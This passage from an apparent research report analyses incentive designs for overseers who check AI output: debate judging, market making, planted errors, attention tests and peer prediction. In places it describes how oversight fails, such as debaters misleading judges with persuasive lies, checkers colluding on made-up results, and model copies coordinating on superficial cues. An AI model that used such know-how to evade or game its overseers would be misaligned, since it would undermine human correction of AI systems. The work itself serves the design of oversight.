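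Judges in this procedure could not see one another's verdicts. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reviews later debate experiments that varied the debaters' strength, used AI judges, or compared debate with other methods. It describes none in which judges saw each other's verdicts, so these experiments provide no direct evidence that seeing other verdicts makes debate judges read less carefully.

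If judges could see each other's verdicts, the scoring rule might give them less reason to check thoroughly. A judge who starts at even odds and becomes certain of the right answer gains 1 point, before any penalty for extra rounds. If she first saw the verdict of a colleague who is right 84% of the time, she could expect to gain at most 0.63 points from further reading. That is over a third less, but still a good reason to read the debate. She has less reason if she doesn't care about the leaderboard, because her wage is the same either way.

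Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and in 74% of sessions with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The researchers found that, in the debates judges got wrong, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38%, stopped after one round in 25%, and stopped immediately after changing her mind in 8%. The two best judges were right in all 36 of their debates, and the top half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time.

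These figures suggest that careful judging matters, but they can't show by how much. The researchers looked for lapses only in debates that judges got wrong, and judges may have made similar lapses in debates they got right. The researchers also didn't randomly assign judges to read for longer. The early stops are still surprising, because the information in a round was worth 0.09 points on average, nearly twice the penalty for requesting another round. Later rounds may have been less informative than the first, or judges may not have thought a place on the leaderboard was worth the extra reading.

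### When the first verdict comes from the AI

In Recchia and colleagues' first study, the verdict participants saw came from the system they were reviewing. The researchers recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four difficult questions in law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants questioned GPT-3.5 about the answers, knowing that it was usually but not always right. They spent about seven minutes on each question and received £18.16.

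Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% that the model achieved alone. Based on the overall figures, they were right about 82% of the time when the model was right. Each participant had one question on which the model's original answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 (38%) answered it correctly. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions or combined information from several questions, so at least some of them did check the model's answers.

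Half of the participants first read arguments for both answers. This didn't detectably improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions that the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues found this advantage in an exploratory analysis. An overseer who sees only an approval might similarly benefit from reading the best case for rejection.

Some participants also knew about a possible £6 bonus, which had no detectable effect. They could earn it only if another AI model became at least ten percentage points more accurate by imitating their questions, and nobody did. Because the bonus didn't reward correct answers, the result is weak evidence about whether paying overseers for accuracy would make them check more carefully.

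In a second study, people researched an AI system's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. More effort doesn't necessarily correct a mistake people have already seen in someone else's answer, because they may look for evidence that supports it. Every member of a panel could spend an hour checking and still be misled by the first verdict.

### How a debate judge should decide

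Even an attentive judge may give debaters the wrong incentives if developers use her decisions to train them. Suppose two AI debaters disagree about the sum of a list too long for her to add up. They are meant to split the list into smaller and smaller parts until they reach a sum she can check. But if one debater answers first and is almost always right, a judge who picks the more probable answer will choose that debater's, whatever the other one says. The first debater then has no reason to break the problem down, and the second gains nothing by finding an error.

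The judge's trust thus weakens the process that was supposed to make the first debater trustworthy, much as traders gain nothing from doing research when prices already reveal what they would find. She could instead rule against whichever debater first makes a claim she can tell is false, but then debaters would be safest avoiding claims she could check.

One proposed solution is for the judge to assume that unchallenged claims are sound. If a debater challenges a smaller claim, the rest of the debate concerns only that claim, and whoever is right about it wins. Each debater then has a reason to look for the other's mistakes, and the judge needs to check only the last step. If several judges could see one another's votes, each might still leave that step to someone else, but they would be less tempted to do so than with a full review because the step takes little effort to check.

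### Showing the running judgment on purpose

*Market making*, an oversight proposal that Recchia and colleagues credit to Hubinger (2020), relies on a visible running judgment. One AI model, the market, predicts what a human judge will conclude after considering the arguments. A second model, the trader, receives this prediction and searches for the argument that will change it most. They repeat this until new arguments no longer change the prediction.

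The trader has a strong reason to check. If the market price implies a 70% probability that a program is correct, and evidence of a bug would lower that to 10%, the trader earns credit for the 60-point change by finding the bug. Unlike the informed traders in the Grossman–Stiglitz model, this trader is rewarded for moving the price before anyone else can use what it found.

However, the scheme rewards arguments for changing the prediction, and a misleading argument can do that too. If the market's probability for the true answer is already 95%, an honest argument can raise it by at most five points, while a persuasive lie might lower it by fifty. The scheme depends on later arguments exposing the lie.

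It also depends on the human judge, because the market is rewarded for distinguishing good arguments from bad ones only if she would do so herself. If she sees the final prediction and adopts it without checking, it will count as correct whatever it is. So on at least some questions, she has to reach her own conclusion without seeing the prediction, and she needs her own reason to do that work.

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version in which copies of one model played the market and the trader, with no human judge. The market gave up to ten judgments, stopping earlier if its last three probabilities were within 20 points of one another. With Qwen models, the market's final answers on five sets of questions were on average 6 to 10 points more accurate than its first answers. With GPT and Llama models, the change ranged from a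 loss of one point to a gain of five.

Some of this improvement may have come from reconsidering alone, because Gho and colleagues didn't test how the models would do with a second look and no trader. The experiment shows that arguments like the trader's can help some models. But the trader was following a prompt and earned nothing for moving the market, so the experiment doesn't test whether a reward would make a trader search harder for errors.

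## Ways to reward and test individual checking

An organisation can counter free riding by giving each overseer a personal incentive to check. It can pay her for what her checking produces or test whether she checked at all.

### The rising price of accuracy

The simplest stake is a bonus for each correct verdict. As the section on market models showed, it must exceed 12.5 units when one output in ten is bad and verdicts are hidden. If a share p of outputs is bad, checking raises an overseer's chance of being right by 0.8p, so a bonus of R covers 1 unit of effort only if

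R > 1.25/p.

The bonus is 125 units when one output in 100 is bad and 1,250 units when one in 1,000 is. An overseer earns it on nearly every output, so in the second case the organisation pays about 1,250 units for each unit of effort.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human–AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary, they argue that a firm may sensibly respond by delaying better AI, by relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable system that keeps reviewers engaged. The problem is milder if the AI fails predictably. Suppose the one bad output in 1,000 is always among ten that look risky. Reviewers can ignore the other 990, and the bonus needed for the ten is back to 12.5 units.

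Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extend the argument to any payment that depends only on which of a worker's answers are correct. This includes random spot checks, bonuses for a high overall score and payment for matching independent colleagues. If each correct answer earns a fixed amount, the pay needed to sustain effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. For more complicated rules, the minimum pay they prove is necessary grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, which triples as the error rate p falls from one in ten to one in 1,000, so some of those rules could be much cheaper.

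### Planted errors

An organisation can also plant errors itself, so that the reward for checking no longer depends on how often the AI fails. Suppose it swaps a share s of the outputs for versions with a known error, and charges an overseer 20 units, her loss in the opening example, for each one she approves. A check catches 80% of them, so the planted errors alone make it worth 16s. This exceeds the cost of 1 when

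s > 1/16 = 6.25%.

If overseers also lose 20 units from each real error, the organisation can plant fewer errors. After a careful colleague's approval, 2.2% of outputs are bad and a check is worth 0.35 units. Planting errors in one of every 24 displayed outputs (4.2%) raises the value of a check to 1 unit. The planted share never has to exceed 6.25%, however good the AI becomes.

With 100 units at stake instead of 20, planting errors in 1.25% of outputs would be enough. The organisation can also pay a bonus for each catch instead of charging for each miss, which requires slightly more than 1 unit per output on average, whichever combination of share and bonus it chooses. Charging for misses spares the organisation the bonus, but even a careful overseer misses a fifth of the planted errors. At a share of 6.25%, she would lose an average of 0.25 units per output through no fault of her own.

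Yin and colleagues prove that planted errors, which they call sentinels, can sustain effort at a finite cost. In their simplest example, a worker's effort, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals the share of tasks with sentinels times the bonus. With sentinels in 5% of tasks and a bonus of 10, she corrects half of the AI's errors, whether the AI fails once in ten tasks or once in a million.

All this assumes that overseers can't recognise a planted error. If they can, they need to look only for errors of that kind. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's answers or reusing its past mistakes. Altered answers are easy to produce but may not look natural. Past mistakes look natural, but the supply is limited, and a better model may make different ones.

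When overseers can see each other's verdicts, one who rejects a planted error reveals it to everyone who votes later. The organisation has to hide that rejection or show a false approval in its place. It can't leave the space blank, since overseers would soon learn that a blank means a planted error.

There is some evidence that people respond to rewards that target the cases where their judgement matters. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that such bonuses, unlike static ones, improved the joint performance of people and AI. They also increased mental workload, and people completed fewer tasks. An organisation that gets overseers to check should expect to need more of their time.

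### When honest work always passes

The incentive to check disappears if honest work never fails a check. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider a network that pays a *prover* to train an AI model and *verifiers* to recompute parts of the training. They prove that if verifiers can report only success or failure, no payment rule can sustain an equilibrium in which the prover always works honestly and the verifiers always check. When the prover is honest, every check succeeds, so a verifier who reports success without checking submits the same report as one who checks, earns the same pay and avoids the recomputation.

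The theorem does not rule out equilibria in which the prover sometimes cheats and verifiers sometimes check, as in the basic checking game. It also assumes that honest work always passes. AI output often contains unintended errors, so the theorem fits AI oversight well only when errors are very rare.

Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by making honest work vary in ways that only a real check can detect. Training involves random choices, which depend on a starting number called a seed. The prover uses a standard seed for most stages of the training and one of two alternative seeds, A or B, for a secret selection of stages, called *flags*. The flags are valid training, so they don't damage the model. The prover commits to the selection in advance. A verifier who recomputes a stage learns which seed it used, and she earns a reward for each flag she reports.

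If there were only one kind of flag, a verifier who found that the standard seed didn't fit would report a flag without looking further, and a prover could pass off a faked stage as a flag. With two kinds, the verifier has to test A or B, because a guess is wrong half the time and a wrong report costs more than a flag earns. Five honest verifiers deciding by majority then have a 50% chance of exposing a faked stage. If two of the five secretly work with the prover, the chance falls to 12.5%.

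The reward for each flag must be more than 1.75 times the cost of checking a stage, and it must be higher when flags are rarer. In the researchers' experiments on small image-recognition models, 20% of stages were flags. A verifier would recompute five stages to find one flag, then recompute that stage again to identify it, so the reward would have to cover six computations. Wholesale fakes never passed the checks in these experiments, but that result doesn't show whether verifiers would bother to run them.

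In this scheme, finding a flag requires the same computation that would expose a fake. Few checks of AI output have this property. For example, if an organisation hid harmless marks in a long report, an overseer could search for them without judging whether the report was accurate.

### Attention tests

An attention test requires a response that a checker can work out only by doing the computation. Mamageishvili and Felten designed one for blockchain rollups. The asserter publishes a random puzzle along with a claim. Each validator combines the puzzle, her secret key and the result she has computed into a code number, and must post a short message if the number is below a threshold. Without the correct result, she can't tell whether she has to post, so she must do the computation even if no message turns out to be required.

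If she checks and is then required to post, she earns a payment b and spends k on posting. If she hasn't checked, she loses her deposit L whenever a post was due. With a checking cost of C, checking is worthwhile when the probability of having to post is greater than

C/(b − k + L).

With the opening example's cost of 1 and loss of 20, and nothing paid or spent on posting, this is 5%. In Mamageishvili and Felten's own example, a check costs $1 and the deposit is $100,000, so testing about one claim in 100,000 would be enough. The validator also needs enough pay to cover her work and the interest she gives up on the deposit, or she will leave. This arrangement gives the rollup an equilibrium in which every validator always checks, which was impossible when validators earned rewards only for catching false claims.

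Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, gives a simpler version that tests one validator at a time. The proposer, who plays the asserter's role, posts a short code that summarises the state of all accounts. Occasionally the system picks a validator at random, who must quickly supply the two codes that combine to produce it. She will have them if she has processed the transactions herself. With N validators, checking pays if its cost is no more than

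(probability of a test × penalty)/N.

Lee assumes that a validator spends $600 a month, or about 14 cents for each ten-minute period. With ten validators and a penalty of $498, the system needs to run a test in 0.28% of periods, or about once every two and a half days. Each validator should therefore face a test about every 25 days. Lee gives a figure of about 75 days, but it is based on a monthly cost of $200. Doubling the number of validators would require twice as many tests or twice the penalty.

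The two codes are the same for everyone, so a lazy checker could ask a diligent one for them. *Proof of Diligence* (Sheng, Rana and colleagues, 2024) ties each checker's proof to her own secret key, which makes a copied proof worthless. But a checker can still sell the underlying result, and buyers can use it to make their own proofs. Sheng and colleagues also show that if checkers can enforce agreements with deposits, they may all agree on a made-up result, which is also an equilibrium and pays them more than honest work. The proposed remedy is a reward for secretly exposing the agreement.

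Ten operators on three continents ran this system on a test network. The test shows that the software works, but not whether the operators would have skipped the checks without it. Lee's results come only from a model. Lee points out that a validator who passes may still be unable to file a valid challenge, as a configuration error at the Kroma rollup showed in 2024.

Some checks of AI output could include an attention test. For example, an overseer who has to run a program could be asked to report a value that appears only during the run. This kind of test does not work for deciding whether a summary is fair, because that produces no such value.

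The nearest equivalent for language-model judges is *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which requires verifiers to report selected values from inside a model to show that they ran it on a given text. Verifiers can process a finished answer all at once instead of word by word, which Wang and colleagues say takes about 1% of the computation needed to generate it. Most of these researchers work for Gradient, the company behind the system. A similar proof could show that a judge model had run, but the model might still have judged badly.

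### Paying overseers by comparing reports

*Peer prediction* pays people according to how their reports compare with other people's, so the organisation doesn't need to know the correct verdicts. Paying for agreement alone would reward overseers who all approve everything. A better scheme subtracts the agreement two overseers would reach by chance, estimated by comparing their verdicts on different outputs. The table applies this to the opening example, where one output in ten is bad.

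| What two overseers do | Agreement on the same output | Agreement on different outputs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both check | 96.8% | 85.3% | 11.5 |
| One checks, the other approves everything | 92% | 92% | 0 |
| Both approve everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One checks, the other copies her verdict | 100% | 85.3% | 14.7 |
| Both reject the longer half of the outputs | 100% | 50% | 50 |

If her colleague checks, an overseer raises her score from 0 to 11.5 by checking too. This gain outweighs the effort of checking if 100 points are worth more than about 8.7 times that effort. An overseer who approves everything scores 0, even if her colleague does the same.

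In the fourth row, the overseer who sees her colleague's verdict and repeats it earns more than an honest checker and saves the effort of checking. Peer prediction therefore works only if overseers report without seeing each other's verdicts.

The last row illustrates the main objection. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that students who grade each other's essays can see the length and formatting at a glance. If they all base their grades on these features, they agree perfectly without reading anything. The researchers prove that when such cues exist, no general scheme based on reports alone can guarantee that honest work earns the highest reward. They also cite three studies in which people reported truthfully and one in which people settled on uninformative answers.

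Gao and colleagues recommend having a trusted grader mark a random sample of essays, rewarding students who agree with the grader and giving everyone else a flat reward. If peer prediction were added, the grader would have to mark more essays, because the reward for matching the grader would have to outweigh what students could gain by coordinating. An earlier grading system of this kind ran for three years in a large class, and its designers report that it worked well. Essays vary in quality, but if nearly all AI outputs are good, marking ordinary ones brings back the contracting paradox, so the sample should include planted errors.

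*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) is more favorable to peer prediction. It proposes a scale on which a scheme scores 1 if it does as well as checking every task against the truth, and 0 if it does no better than paying at random. A scheme with a high score could save a lot of money where expert answers are expensive.

In *Monitoring experts*, Azrieli (2021) proves that the cheapest contract of this kind pays experts only when they all report the same thing. Azrieli admits that they could agree on an answer without doing any work, but argues that this is difficult if they can't communicate and neither answer stands out. In AI oversight, "approve" does stand out, because most outputs are good. Copies of one language model may also respond to the same superficial cues without communicating, and even honest judges can be rewarded when they make the same mistake.

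Similar schemes are already in use. Azrieli notes that Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, lets employers pay workers only for answers that match those of other workers. In 2013 the US National Science Foundation tried a similar approach with grant applicants who reviewed each other's proposals. Applicants whose rankings differed from the group's risked a lower ranking for their own proposals.

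*Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable* (Bohren and Kravitz, 2013) shows that comparing workers' answers costs a firm much less when it judges work in batches. In the paper's example, workers screen images for a website, and about 5% of the images are obscene. Looking at an image costs a worker 2 cents of her time. If two workers screen each image and the firm pays only for matching answers, a worker who calls everything acceptable still gets paid 95% of the time. Looking raises her chance of being paid by five percentage points, so the wage must be 40 cents per image to cover the 2 cents of effort, and two workers cost 80 cents.

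If the firm instead pays for ten images together, and only when all ten answers match, a worker who never looks gets paid just 60% of the time. A payment of about 50 cents per batch is then enough to make her look at all ten images, which lowers the cost for two workers to just under 10 cents per image.

Batches would also lessen the contracting paradox. Yin and colleagues' result applies to a fixed number of tasks, but an organisation could use larger batches as errors become rarer. Suppose that one output in 1,000 is bad and an overseer is paid only if all her verdicts in a batch of 1,000 prove correct. With the opening example's check, an expected payment of about 1.8 units per output is enough, compared with about 1,250 when each verdict earns its own bonus. However, someone must find out the truth about all 1,000 outputs, and a careful overseer still loses her pay for 18% of batches.

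Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, combine planted flags with peer prediction, so no trusted party has to settle disputes. They prove that a verifier who skips the check can't expect to profit if the other verifiers are honest, but it is harder to guarantee that all of them will be honest.

### Paying for improvement

If the truth eventually comes out, an organisation can pay overseers for improving the panel's estimate. Suppose each overseer sees the current probability that an output is good and may change it. Once the answer is known, she earns

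log₂(new probability of the correct answer / old probability of the correct answer).

An overseer who finds a bug might lower the panel's estimated probability that the output is good from 90% to 10%. She gains 3.2 points if the output turns out to be bad and loses 3.2 if it turns out to be good. An overseer who repeats the current estimate scores zero. Rewarding agreement would instead favor overseers who copy, as the opening section explained.

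Improvement pay gives nothing to overseers who copy, so an organisation can afford to pay a high rate per point. It doesn't make a check more informative. In the opening example, a check is worth 0.33 points to the first overseer and only 0.11 to one who has seen a careful colleague's approval. But at 9 units per point, the second overseer's check covers its cost, and her expected pay is only about 1 unit.

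The overseer also has to accept losses. If she checks, finds nothing and raises the estimate, but the output later proves bad, she owes about 21 units. When only one output in 1,000 is bad, she would have to risk about 270 units to make a single check worthwhile. Improvement pay therefore keeps wages from rising as bad outputs become rarer, but it requires larger and larger deposits.

When errors are rare, the logarithmic formula gives overseers more reason to distinguish a small risk from a tiny one than a common alternative based on squared errors does. If an output proves bad, an overseer who put the chance of this at 1% scores 6.6 points more under the logarithmic formula than one who put it at 0.01%. Under the squared-error formula, the difference is only 0.02 points on a scale from 0 to 1.

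### Using fewer overseers

An organisation might do better with a smaller panel. In the blind-panel model, one named overseer catches 80% of bad outputs, while five who share responsibility catch 44%. With planted errors or another effective incentive, two overseers would both check and together catch 96%. But a second check of every output stops 1.6 more bad outputs per 100 outputs, so it is worth the effort only if each bad output does more than 62.5 units of harm. A third check stops another 0.32 per 100 and is worth the effort only above 312.5 units.

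Azrieli gives another reason to concentrate effort. Suppose a yes-or-no question has even odds, and the same total effort can produce any of three groups of experts. If three experts are each right two times in three, the best use of their reports gives the correct answer 74% of the time. With two experts who are each right three times in four, the figure is 75%. With one who is right seven times in eight and another who is right five times in eight, it is 87.5%. However, doubling one person's effort may more than double the strain on her, which limits how far an organisation should concentrate effort.

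When a single overseer is responsible, she has nobody to copy, but she has no reason to check once errors are rare enough. Planted errors and individual feedback can still help, but peer prediction can't, because there is no second report to compare with hers.

### The designs compared

The table includes commit-reveal and individual feedback, which earlier sections covered, alongside the designs above.

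| Design | Does it address free riding or copying? | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for correct verdicts | Free riding, while errors are common | Pay that rises steeply as errors become rare | Proofs |
| Planted errors | Both, if nobody can see true verdicts on planted items | Making realistic errors, plus bonuses | Proofs; indirect evidence from targeted bonuses |
| Flags in AI training | Free riding; copying too if reports are sealed | Extra computation and rewards | Proofs; tests on small models |
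| Attention tests | Free riding; copying only if checkers can't share results | Deposits and extra messages | Models; one trial on a test network |
| Peer prediction | Free riding in blind panels; neither in visible ones | Duplicate checks | Conflicting theory; mixed experiments |
| Pay for improvement | Both | Learning the truth; large deposits when errors are rare | Mathematical argument |
| Commit-reveal | Copying | Delay | Simulations on real records, with mixed results |
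| Individual feedback | Free riding | Recording each person's work | Small laboratory experiments |
| One named overseer | Both, if errors are common enough for her to check | No second check | Models |
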